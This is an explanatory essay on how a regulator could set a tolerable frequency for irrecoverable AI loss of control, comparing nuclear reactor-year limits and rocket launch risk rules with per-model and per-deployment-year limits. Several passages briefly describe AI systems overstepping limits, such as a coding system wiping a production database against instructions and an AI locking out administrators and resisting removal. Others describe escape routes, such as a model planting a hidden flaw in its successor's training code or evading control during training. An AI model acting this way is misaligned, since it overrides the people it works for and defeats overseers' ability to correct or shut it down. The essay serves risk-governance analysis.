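# Units and Tolerable Frequencies for Irrecoverable AI Loss of Control

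## What would a loss-of-control frequency measure?

Regulators of dangerous industries often limit how frequently the worst accidents may happen. Aviation authorities have such a limit for failures that would bring down an aircraft, and nuclear regulators have several for reactor accidents. A comparable limit for AI would apply to permanent loss of human control, meaning that people could never again correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Very little has been written about such a limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that the companies building the most capable models did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. No regulator or developer appears to have set a numerical limit for loss of control since then.

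Any such number would need a unit. A limit of "1 in 100,000" is meaningless until one knows per what. Two limits that Koessler and colleagues quote show how much hangs on this. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The aviation figure looks 100,000 times stricter. But a year has 8,760 hours, so the same limit would allow an aircraft that never landed about 1 chance in 114,000 per year, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about eleven. (The two limits also concern different harms, which no change of unit can fix.)

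### Reactor-years, core damage and large releases

The usual unit in nuclear regulation is the reactor-year, which is one calendar year in the operating life of one reactor, whatever power it runs at. Five reactors that operate through the same year make five reactor-years. The definition comes from the *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, published in 2013 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

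Core damage means that the reactor's fuel has lost its covering of water and become so hot that engineers expect severe damage to it. Analysts often define its onset by a temperature, such as 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in the metal cladding around the fuel. The fuel may not have melted by then, and people outside may be unharmed, because the containment (the steel or concrete shell around the reactor) may keep the radioactive material in. A large early release happens when the containment also fails and a lot of radioactive material escapes before emergency services can protect the people nearby. Core damage frequency and large early release frequency are the estimated rates of these two events, normally per reactor-year. The customary American ceilings are 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, according to What is Nuclear's web page *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*.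 Both ceilings derive from goals about the risk of death to people living near a plant.

The goals are about deaths, and the reason for also limiting earlier events is mostly practical. To estimate the risk of death, an analyst has to work out how the core could be damaged, how the containment could then fail, where the wind would carry the material, how many people live there and what dose each would receive. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, describes that full calculation as more complex and resource-intensive than estimating the frequencies of core damage and a large early release. The NRC, in a set of questions and answers from 2016, likewise defends these two frequencies as approximate stand-ins that are easier to compute. Core damage frequency stands in for the risk of a later death from cancer, and large early release frequency for the risk of a prompt death. A measurable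 earlier event used this way is called a surrogate metric.

Even in nuclear safety, some of the events being counted lack an agreed definition. As of its 2013 glossary, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had never approved a formal definition of a "large release", though its staff had considered several, including any release that would cause at least one early death. The term is hard to define because health effects depend on population and weather as well as the amount released, so a release that counts as large near a town may not count as large in a sparsely populated area.

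### Which loss of control

"Loss of control" is a far looser term than core damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went through 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one official or expert definition of the term. Only 12 of them contained enough detail for a rough estimate of the economic damage. From these the researchers drew up three degrees:

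- **Deviation** is a small harm that people can easily stop. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people do contain it in the end. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, until people pull the systems offline and slowly recover.
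- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the leading case.

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of economic loss, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Bounded becomes Strict at existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues do not claim that either boundary is exact. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall under Bounded and four under Strict, and all four Strict scenarios are extinctions.

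Irrecoverable loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot regain that ability. It is as permanent as the Strict degree, but Stix and colleagues define Strict by the harm done. Loss of control could be irrecoverable before anyone had died, since people could in principle live for a long time beside a system they were unable to stop. The two milder degrees fall outside the definition however much harm they do, because people regain control, although a Bounded event might develop into a Strict one.

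The count depends heavily on the definition. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers the wiped database, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year on such events would be unachievable from the start. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant it so broadly. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues think no system on the market comes near that.

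Counting losses of control also requires being able to date them, at least in principle, and loss of control has no measurable marker like the cladding temperature in a reactor. Stix and colleagues call it potentially a "creeping problem", in which the moment control was lost may be difficult to identify. Permanence makes dating harder, because people would learn that a loss was permanent only after their attempts at recovery had failed.

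### From a rate to a probability

A frequency is the average number of events per unit of exposure, and the exposure unit is whatever follows the word "per". A probability is a number between 0 and 1 with no unit, so the NRC's glossary treats using the two words interchangeably as a mistake. In the NRC's example, a plant loses its outside electricity supply with a frequency of 0.05 per year. The gaps between power cuts average twenty years, but two could still fall in the same month. For a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the average gap is 10,000 years, which the NRC calls a theoretical concept. The frequency is useful because it can be converted into a probability over a period that somebody cares about.

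The conversion takes a few steps. Suppose that the rate is λ per year, that it stays constant, and that what happens in one stretch of time has no bearing on the next. Cut a period of T years into n short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without an event is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get shorter. The probability of at least one event is what remains:

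P = 1 − exp(−λT)

At 1% a year for 50 years, λT is 0.5 and P is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 50%, which is too high because it counts a future with several events once for each event. The difference is negligible for small risks. At 1 in 100,000 per year over 50 years, both methods give about 0.05%.

Exposure in the formula can be measured in units other than calendar time, such as reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, accumulates 5,000 reactor-years in 50 years. The product is again 0.5, so the chance of at least one core damage accident is 39%. A thousand AI models in constant service, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing an irrecoverable loss of control, would reach the same 39% over 50 years.

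Pooling of this kind requires the pooled systems to be similar in ways that affect risk. After the 2011 Fukushima accidents, several researchers estimated accident rates directly from the worldwide record. The NRC objected that such estimates treat all plants as if they had the same design and operating conditions, when plants differ in ways that greatly affect risk and have changed in response to earlier accidents. The objection also applies to AI models, which differ from one another at least as much.

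A constant rate is not a safe assumption for a technology that changes every few months. If the rate varies, the sum of the yearly rates replaces λT in the probability formula 1 − e^(−λT). A constant rate of 0.1% per year would give a total probability of about 1% over ten years. If the rate started at 0.1% and doubled every year, the ten yearly rates would sum to 1.023 and the probability would be about 64%.

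### An event that can happen only once

The reactor fleet and the thousand models both have a figure of 1% per year, but a core damage accident can happen more than once. The other reactors are still there afterward, and engineers find out what went wrong. The average number of accidents over the 50 years is 0.5. An irrecoverable loss of control of the whole world's affairs can happen only once, so the average number over the same period is 0.39, which is also the probability that it happens. "Events per year" is therefore a poor description of the 1% in that case.

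The 1% is then the chance that the event happens in a given year, provided that it has not happened before. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. Seen from today, the chance that the event happens in the thirtieth year is only about 0.75%, because there is about a 25% chance that it will have happened earlier. If the thirtieth year arrives and the event has not happened, the chance for that year is still 1%.

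Any constant rate, however small, makes the event almost certain to happen eventually. The total probability stays below 100% only if the rate falls fast enough. For example, a rate that starts at 1% a year and halves every year gives a total probability of about 2% over all future time.

Nobody can estimate the rate of irrecoverable loss of control by counting occurrences, because the count will be zero for as long as anyone can act on it. A few years of zeros fit a rate of 1 in 100 a year almost as well as a rate of 1 in a million. The NRC reserves estimation by counting for events that have occurred many times, and core damage is already too rare to qualify comfortably. Evidence for a limit on irrecoverable loss of control would have to come from something other than counts.

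### The estimate and the limit

An estimated frequency is a judgement of how often an event would happen, given how people build and run the system. A tolerable frequency is the highest frequency that a decision-maker will accept. No measurement can determine it, because it depends on what people stand to gain and who would be harmed.

Comparing an estimated frequency with a limit requires choosing a number to represent the estimate, because an estimate of a rare event is a range. In an NRC example, a plant's core damage frequency has a 5% chance of being below 1 in a million per reactor-year and a 5% chance of being above 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is nearly three times as high, at about 1 in 37,000, because the high end of the range pulls it up. The plant would therefore meet a limit of 1 in 50,000 if judged by its median but not if judged by its mean. The NRC's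 guidance for changes to a plant's licence uses the mean, as one consideration among several. The NRC's limits are also less binding than they look from outside, because an NRC policy paper records the instruction that safety goals serve "in a more generic sense and not to make specific licensing decisions".

British regulators distinguish tolerable risk from acceptable risk, and the distinction matters for any AI limit. Koessler and colleagues report that a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In effect, the operator must take every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A plant at 1 in 100,000 is well inside the upper limit but must still fit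 a cheap valve that would bring the risk down to 1 in 200,000.

### Per what?

Four exposure units are worth considering for irrecoverable loss of control. A limit per model would give each AI model one risk allowance, regardless of how long it is in service or how many users it has. A limit per deployment-year would cover one model in service for one year, including use inside the developer, and is the closest equivalent to the reactor-year. A limit per unit of compute would count the calculations used to train or run models. A limit could also depend on capability level, so that a model's allowance changed with what it could do. Regulators and developers already use compute and capability to trigger extra precautions, which is different from using them as the denominator of a frequency.

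The world-year, meaning one calendar year of all AI activity everywhere, underlies all four units. Because irrecoverable loss of control could happen only once, and to everyone, the frequencies allowed in any other unit add up to a total per world-year, even if nobody has stated it. For example, if a thousand models are each allowed 1 in 100,000 per deployment-year, the total is 1% per world-year.

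## How did nuclear regulators arrive at a limit per reactor-year?

For about twenty years, American regulators licensed reactors without estimating how often a serious accident would happen. They made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required designs that could cope with them. They had no method for calculating the remaining risk until the government's Reactor Safety Study in 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history Hossein Nourbakhsh wrote for the agency in 2025.

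Proposals for a limit came before the method. In 1973 staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that accidents causing radiation doses above those in the siting rules, such as 25 rem to the whole body, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel, proposed the same frequency for accidents about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The second proposal was much looser because it covered only much worse accidents.

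In 1979 an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania severely damaged a reactor's core, and the presidential commission that investigated it recommended that the NRC explain its safety objectives better. The agency proposed goals in 1982, began a trial of a revised version in 1983, and issued its final Safety Goal Policy Statement in August 1986.

### Adding 0.1% to a neighbour's risk

Under the policy, people near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". Two numerical objectives quantify this goal. For an average person within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents that Americans generally face. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

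About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, and 0.1% of that rate is 5 in 10 million. About 2 in 1,000 die of cancer each year, and 0.1% of that rate is 2 in a million. NEI 18-04, an industry method endorsed by the NRC in 2020 for licensing new types of reactor, gives both figures per plant-year.

The commissioners who run the NRC chose 0.1% by judgment. They thought it low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it, and added that a larger share would not necessarily be significant. Many commenters from the nuclear industry had asked for 1%, which would have allowed ten times as much risk to neighbours.

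Both objectives limit the risk to one person, so the same two numbers apply to a plant beside a city and a plant beside a village. In 1980 the Advisory Committee had also proposed limits on total deaths, with a small extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once. The final policy has no numerical objective of that kind.

The NRC has no goal for contaminated land either, although its staff acknowledged that Chernobyl had shown how much contamination could harm a society. In 2000 the staff advised against a numerical goal because they could not reliably predict contamination far from a plant. After the Fukushima accidents the commissioners considered a separate policy on property damage, but in 2013 they chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead.

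### From deaths to releases and core damage

Large early release frequency is the NRC's stand-in for the risk of prompt death, and a multiplication connects the two:

risk of prompt death = large early release frequency × chance that such a release kills a given neighbour

In 1997 the NRC's staff proposed a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for large early releases. Based on existing risk assessments, they judged that this value would ensure the prompt-death objective "without undue conservatism". The objective's limit of 5 in 10 million is 5% of that ceiling, so the ceiling satisfies the objective as long as a large early release has no more than a 5% chance of killing an average person within a mile. That chance depends on the weather, the size of the release and the speed of the evacuation. If it were 20%, the ceiling would have to drop to 1 in 400,000.

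For cancer, dividing 2 in a million by a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 in the same way gives 2%. A plant at that frequency meets the cancer objective if a core damage accident would give an average person within ten miles no more than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer.

The core damage figure is older than the objective it now serves. In 1980, the Advisory Committee proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 for large-scale melting of the fuel. It doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that the frequency was much lower, given earthquakes, sabotage and the many ways several things can fail together. The committee therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted, so that the containment would have to provide the rest of the protection.

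Two industry proposals from 1981 based the same figure, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, on risk across the whole fleet. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to be running. At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 200 reactors would average one such accident every 50 years. General Atomics, a reactor company, wanted plants to prevent public injury from any accident with an even chance of happening during the whole projected lifetime of the American nuclear programme. It associated that lifetime with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, at which an accident has an even chance of happening within about 6,900 reactor-years.

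The commissioners left the core damage figure out of the 1986 policy. By 1990 they were calling it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark", and they also accepted a 1-in-10 chance of containment failure after core damage as an objective for the next generation of designs. Multiplying the two figures gives 1 in 100,000, the same as the later ceiling for large early releases.

### The 1-in-a-million large release

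In the 1986 policy, the commissioners also proposed, for their staff to examine, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They did not define a large release, and when the staff proposed a definition based on early deaths, the commissioners asked for one based only on the plant. The staff therefore tried to define a large release as a fixed amount of radioactive material.

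Regulators gave up trying to define a large release in 1993. Their calculations for a representative site showed that any definition, combined with a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. For example, suppose a release is just large enough to kill one of the 1,000 people who live within a mile. Each of them has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying if it happens. At one release per million reactor-years, each faces a risk of 1 in a billion per year, which is 500 times below the objective for prompt death.

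In 1995 EPRI proposed a more workable measure that counted only *early* releases and defined them by physical events that an engineer could model. One criterion was a hole in the containment big enough to empty it within an hour, opening no later than four hours after the reactor vessel failed. The NRC's staff adopted the measure in 1997 with a less exact definition. In 2000 the commissioners agreed to write the two ceilings into the policy, and the staff's draft dropped the 1-in-a-million figure. The commissioners then declined to issue the new text, so the 1986 policy remains unchanged.

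### Guidelines, with one possible exception

The ceilings come into use when the owner of an existing plant wants to change something that its licence covers, such as how often it tests its pumps. The relevant document is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. It sorts requests by how much risk the change would add, per reactor-year:

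| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the request, normally without needing the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage, or 1 in 100,000 for large early releases |
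| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

If a plant with a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 proposes a change that would add 3 in a million, its total would stay below 1 in 10,000, so the NRC would consider the request. It would not consider the same change at a plant already at 2 in 10,000. For approval, the owner must also show that the plant keeps its safety margins and its several independent layers of protection, and must monitor the effects afterwards. The guide also covers tracking cumulative changes, which is necessary because a hundred changes that each added slightly less than 1 in a million could together add up to nearly the whole 1 in 10,000 limit.

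For existing reactors, these figures are guidelines, not legal limits. Compliance with the NRC's regulatory guides is "not required", and the lines between the regions in this guide are "intentionally blurry" so that the agency keeps its discretion. The NRC has also said that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation". A plant whose estimate rose above 1 in 10,000 would not break the law by doing so, but the agency would expect its owner to look for ways to reduce the estimate. The legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which the agency presumes a plant meets if it follows the detailed engineering rules. In 1990 the commissioners refused to turn the numerical objectives into licensing requirements because the estimates were too uncertain.

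The figures still affect some NRC decisions. To order an upgrade that goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC must show that the upgrade would substantially improve safety. It treats a reduction in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as clearly substantial.

A new set of licensing rules, Part 53, may be an exception. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, recounts how the NRC's staff drafted a rule that would for the first time have required applicants to show that a plant met the two health objectives, which the commissioners rejected. The proposed version that followed would have required each applicant to propose its own overall risk measure and show that the plant complied with it, so a new plant could have had a binding risk figure. White works for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which had itself argued against the staff's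 draft. The agency published the final rule on March 30, 2026, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction*.

### The British bands

Many other countries also express their safety goals mainly as core damage frequencies. Britain's figures for the risk of death allow a more direct comparison with the American health objectives. The two American objectives add up to 2.5 in a million, which is forty times below Britain's "unacceptable" level of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and slightly above its "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million. (The sum is rough, since the American objectives cover people at different distances.)

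A British operator must also keep reducing a risk that lies between the two levels, whereas an American plant that meets the objectives has no such duty under the policy. The United States considered a system much closer to the British one in 1980, when the Advisory Committee proposed an upper limit and a lower goal for each kind of risk. Plants would still have had to make improvements that cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death avoided, or $5 million per early death. The commissioners removed the words "as low as reasonably achievable" from the goals in 1983.

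In 1981, Chauncey Starr of the American research institute EPRI proposed a maximum of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the same as Britain's upper figure. He chose it because people normally accept about that much risk in everyday life.

### What a reactor-year leaves out

A reactor-year counts a small reactor the same as a large one. Some early proposals used electricity as the unit instead, at least for total deaths. The Advisory Committee's 1980 goal was fewer than two delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, with an upper limit of ten. Ten billion kilowatt-hours is slightly more than a 1,000-megawatt reactor can generate in a year. The committee chose the upper limit by comparing nuclear power with coal, whose pollution it estimated would kill between 10 and 200 people for the same output. A limit per kilowatt-hour ties the permitted harm to the benefit people receive, so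 the permitted total grows with output.

A limit per reactor also permits more risk at a site with more reactors. Suppose six reactors share a site and each just meets the ceiling of 1 in 100,000 per year for large early releases. If their accidents never coincide, the site's release frequency is 6 in 100,000 per year. If each release has a 5% chance of killing a given neighbour, that neighbour's risk is 3 in a million per year, six times the objective for prompt death.

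Reactors on one site can also fail together. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its six reactors melted down. If three reactors each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be 1 in a trillion. If one flood can disable all three, the chance is about as high as the chance of that flood. The figure per reactor does not distinguish between these cases.

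Small modular reactors, which manufacturers intend to install in groups, make the problem more common. Twelve 75-megawatt modules produce about as much electricity as one 900-megawatt reactor. If every reactor just met the 1-in-10,000 ceiling and the modules failed independently, the group would have a core damage accident about once in 830 years on average, and the large reactor once in 10,000 years. Each module accident would probably be smaller, because a module contains less radioactive material, but core damage frequency does not reflect that either.

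Counting per plant-year solves part of this problem. The NEI 18-04 method adds up the risk from all the accidents a plant's designers must consider, and the total must stay within 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. Twelve modules in one plant share that allowance, so each gets on average about 4 in 100 million for prompt death, and adding a thirteenth means the others must become safer. But two plants with separate licences on the same site would still each have their own allowance. A limit per site-year would close that gap if it covered everything that could harm the same neighbours.

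Neither change accounts for the size of the fleet. At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would average one core damage accident per decade. The Atomic Industrial Forum had a particular number of reactors in mind when it proposed the figure, but the limit stays the same when a country builds more. EPRI and General Electric adopted a stricter target of 1 in 100,000 for their next designs. EPRI described it as protection for the owner's investment, since core damage destroys an expensive plant even when nobody outside is hurt. The commissioners praised the target in 1990 but declined to make it a requirement.

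### Why the unit works for reactors

Despite these gaps, the reactor-year is a practical unit, largely because reactors are easy to count. Each has a licence and a fixed site, and even the United States, which has the world's largest fleet, operates fewer than a hundred. A reactor runs for decades, usually near full power, so one year is much like the next. An estimate made this year will therefore still be meaningful in five years.

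Reactors of one type also resemble each other enough to share a ceiling. In 1990 the commissioners wanted every reactor in a design class to have the same subsidiary objectives, but they let objectives differ between classes, such as water-cooled and gas-cooled reactors. The ceilings in Regulatory Guide 1.174 apply only to light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water. Core damage frequency means little for a design whose fuel is already liquid, which is one reason designers of new types may propose their own measures under Part 53.

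AI models have few of these properties. Developers often replace a leading model within months, so many are never in full service for even one year. Models are also harder to count than reactors, because a developer may change a model without changing its name, customers may train their own variants, and anyone can copy a model whose weights are public. Successive models can differ in ability far more than two light-water reactors differ in risk. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so the count may be manageable if a regulator includes only those models and ignores their copies and variants.

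Exposure also varies over time. A model might have a few hundred testers in one month and millions of users two months later, some of whom let it run programs on their computers, but both months add the same amount to a count of deployment-years.

Some routes to loss of control involve an AI system that works against the people overseeing it, which a reactor does not do. The closest nuclear counterpart is sabotage, which the NRC left out of its 1983 policy because the agency had no basis for measuring the risk. Engineers instead estimate a frequency per reactor-year from events such as pump failures and floods.

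## Can the count be kept per model or per year of deployment?

Developers replace AI models within months, so the same numerical limit can allow twice or half as much total risk, depending on whether it applies per model or per year of deployment.

### One allowance per release

Under a per-model limit, a developer would estimate the chance that a model will ever cause an irrecoverable loss of control, and hold the model back if the estimate was too high. This suits how developers already make decisions. Koessler and colleagues think that the risks could largely come from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. In their example, which has no time period, a company that releases a system might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody uses it to acquire a biological weapon.

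Developers also often publish a system card with a new model that describes its intended uses, its limitations and the tests they ran. A per-model estimate could go there, but system cards are still patchy as a basis for regulation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of such documents as uneven and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

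Rocket launches offer the closest precedent. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* allows an operator to begin a flight only if the expected number of public casualties is at most 1 in 10,000. This number is an average over all possible outcomes of the flight, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of hurting one person counts the same as a 1-in-a-million chance of hurting a hundred. The risk to any one member of the public must also be at most 1 in a million per launch. The limits are higher for staff at neighbouring launch operations, at 2 in 10,000 expected casualties for the group and a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each person.

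A limit on irrecoverable loss of control would have to count the event instead of the casualties, since people could lose control permanently before anyone was hurt. Launch operators must also protect the public against the worst accidents, and one way is to fit a system that can abort the flight, but in an irrecoverable loss of control any comparable safeguard has already failed.

American regulators have had to decide how much of a mission one allowance should cover. According to Koessler and colleagues, until 2016 a launch had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. A launch with 40 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the others would have failed, although its total was 50. In 2016 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, replaced these with a single limit for all three hazards, which Koessler and colleagues give as 100 in a million. It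 also set separate limits for launch and reentry, so a vehicle that does both can use the allowance twice.

Per-launch counting works partly because a flight is short. For an orbital launch, operators count the risk from liftoff until the rocket reaches orbit, which often takes minutes. An AI model might be in use for two months or ten years, and on the day of release its developer would have to forecast the risk over that whole period.

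The American rule also sets no limit on the yearly total. A hundred launches a year at the per-launch limit add up to 0.01 expected casualties, and a thousand add up to 0.1. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, a book chapter on launch risk, compares a yearly count to the average number of people lightning kills each year, and a per-mission count to the average number an earthquake injures. The second figure does not help much unless one also knows how often earthquakes happen.

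### What counts as one model

It is hard to say how many models a company has released. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on an index of general capability, lists at least 14 models in OpenAI's GPT-5 line between August 2025 and April 2026. They include small versions called mini and nano, more powerful ones called Pro, and a coding model. The 14 names share six version numbers, from 5 to 5.5. At 1 in 10,000 per model, OpenAI's allowance for those nine months would be 14 in 10,000 if a regulator counted names and 6 in 10,000 if it counted version numbers.

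Updates and settings cause similar trouble. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Epoch AI gives the version from November 2024 its own entry. On the other hand, it treats Claude Opus 4.6 as one model at five different settings for how much the model reasons before answering. These are sensible choices for an index of capability. A regulator would need rules of its own, and every candidate has a drawback:

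- **One allowance per name** lets the developer decide how many allowances it gets.
- **One allowance per large training run** would treat everything that grows out of the run as a single model. That includes versions that customers have trained further on their own data, some of which may have lost the safeguards of the original.
- **One allowance per change to the weights** (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves) would turn every minor update into a new model with a new allowance.

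Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per model and a developer expects a model to carry a risk of 1.5 in 10,000 over one year of service. That model would exceed the limit. If the developer instead plans to replace it after six months with a slightly altered version under a new name, each version carries a risk of 0.75 in 10,000 and meets the limit, although the public faces the same total risk over the year.

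The launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations contain a partial remedy. An operator must track the configuration of every safety-critical system and document which versions it used for each licensed flight. After a flight, it must resolve anything unexpected that bears on public safety before that vehicle flies again. The equivalent for an AI model would be a record of its weights, standing instructions, tools and safeguards. Recording only the weights would not be enough because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, what an advanced model can do also depends on its prompts, its tools and other software around it. Giving an old model control of a computer may add more risk than replacing it with a new one that only answers questions.

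A separate problem is that if every release brings a new allowance, the total risk allowed depends on how often companies choose to release. Anthropic alone released at least nine models between August 2025 and June 2026, by Epoch AI's list. The lead on Epoch AI's index also changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for about a year after March 2023, but when Epoch AI published the comparison in 2026, the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, had lasted only a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Customers go on using a model after a rival overtakes it, so those seven weeks show how fast new models arrive, not how long each one stays in service.

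### A rate for time in service

Under a limit per deployment-year, a model deployed for three months has a quarter of the allowance of one deployed for a year. This unit suits risks that build up with use, and yearly reviews in which the developer re-estimates the risk using what it has learned.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period may work well for AI because it matches the yearly business cycle. Their period sets how soon a harm must happen to count, which is different from how long a model is in service. Longer periods capture more of the harm, and shorter ones are easier to assess. Their example of a harm that a 12-month period would miss is a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

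Loss of control could have a similar delay. A model could plant a hidden flaw in the code for training its successor, and the successor could escape human control two years later, when the earlier model may be out of service. A 12-month window would leave out this loss, so a limit per deployment-year should count a loss against the model that caused it, however late it comes.

Koessler and colleagues also argue that a shorter period needs a stricter limit, because it contains a smaller share of the total risk. If risk is steady, a limit of 12 in 100,000 per year is the same as 1 in 100,000 per month. A regulator that moved from a yearly to a monthly limit and kept the old number would allow twelve times as much risk.

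The risk from an AI model is unlikely to be steady, because use varies, attackers find ways around the model's safeguards and the developer fixes some of the gaps. An annual average hides these changes. If a model carried a risk of 8 in 100,000 in its first month and almost none afterwards, it would meet a limit of 10 in 100,000 per deployment-year, even though its risk in that month was almost ten times the permitted rate. For an event that can happen only once, the total matters more than the peak, but the developer would still want its strongest precautions in the first month.

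The more serious gap is the time before service begins, because a model might evade control during training, when it has no deployment-years. Suppose that each training run carries a risk of 5 in 100,000, that service adds 2 in 100,000 per year, and that the limit is 10 in 100,000 per deployment-year. A developer that replaces its model every three months does four training runs a year, so its total annual risk is 22 in 100,000. It reports 2 and passes if the estimate covers only service, but reports 22 and fails if the estimate also assigns each training run's risk to the service that follows. It could comply by keeping each model for a full year, which would reduce the figure to 7.

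Even that method misses a model that a developer trains and never uses, which adds risk and no service to charge it to. One answer is to copy the FAA's split between launch and reentry, with one limit for training each model and another for each year in service. If developers train N models a year, each with an allowance of a for training, and then use each of them for t years at an allowance of r per year, the total allowed per calendar year is

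N × (a + r × t)

Setting r to zero gives a limit purely per model, and setting a to zero gives a limit purely per deployment-year.

Outsiders can see only part of the time that this formula needs. Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to December 2024 and the release of the version Epoch tested to April 2025, nearly four months later. It also lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased. A developer's internal use counts towards deployment-years, but only the developer knows when that use started and how many people were involved.

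Deployments of open-weight models have the opposite problem, because they have no end date. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Other companies may also serve it to customers. Epoch AI, for example, tested the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 partly through Fireworks, an American hosting company. If developers publish ten such models a year and all stay in use, there will be 100 in use after ten years. At 1 in 10,000 per deployment-year, their combined allowance would be 1% a year.

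A per-model limit avoids that growth, but it requires the developer to estimate the risk over all future use. If the rate of risk were constant, that estimate would approach certainty as the period of use got longer. A regulator could limit the forecast to a fixed period, perhaps five years, on the argument that old models matter less once much more capable ones exist. That argument fails if people keep giving the old models better tools.

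### Eight models a year

Suppose developers release eight models a year and each stays in service for half a year. On average, four models are in service at any moment, which makes four deployment-years per calendar year. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the total allowed per calendar year is 8 in 10,000 if the limit is per model and 4 in 10,000 if it is per deployment-year. The table shows how these totals change when developers release or deploy models differently.

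| Case | Models released per year | Time in service | Deployment-years per calendar year | Total allowed, limit per model | Total allowed, limit per deployment-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 6 months | 4 | 8 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Twice as many models, half the service life | 16 | 3 months | 4 | 16 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Ten times as many copies of each model | 8 | 6 months | 4 | 8 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
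| Models stay in service for two years | 8 | 2 years | 16 | 8 in 10,000 | 16 in 10,000 |

An annual risk of 4 in 10,000 gives a 2% chance of irrecoverable loss of control over 50 years. Annual risks of 8 and 16 in 10,000 give about 4% and nearly 8%. The per-model limit allows more total risk than the per-deployment-year limit if models serve for less than a year on average, the same if they serve for one year, and less if they serve for longer.

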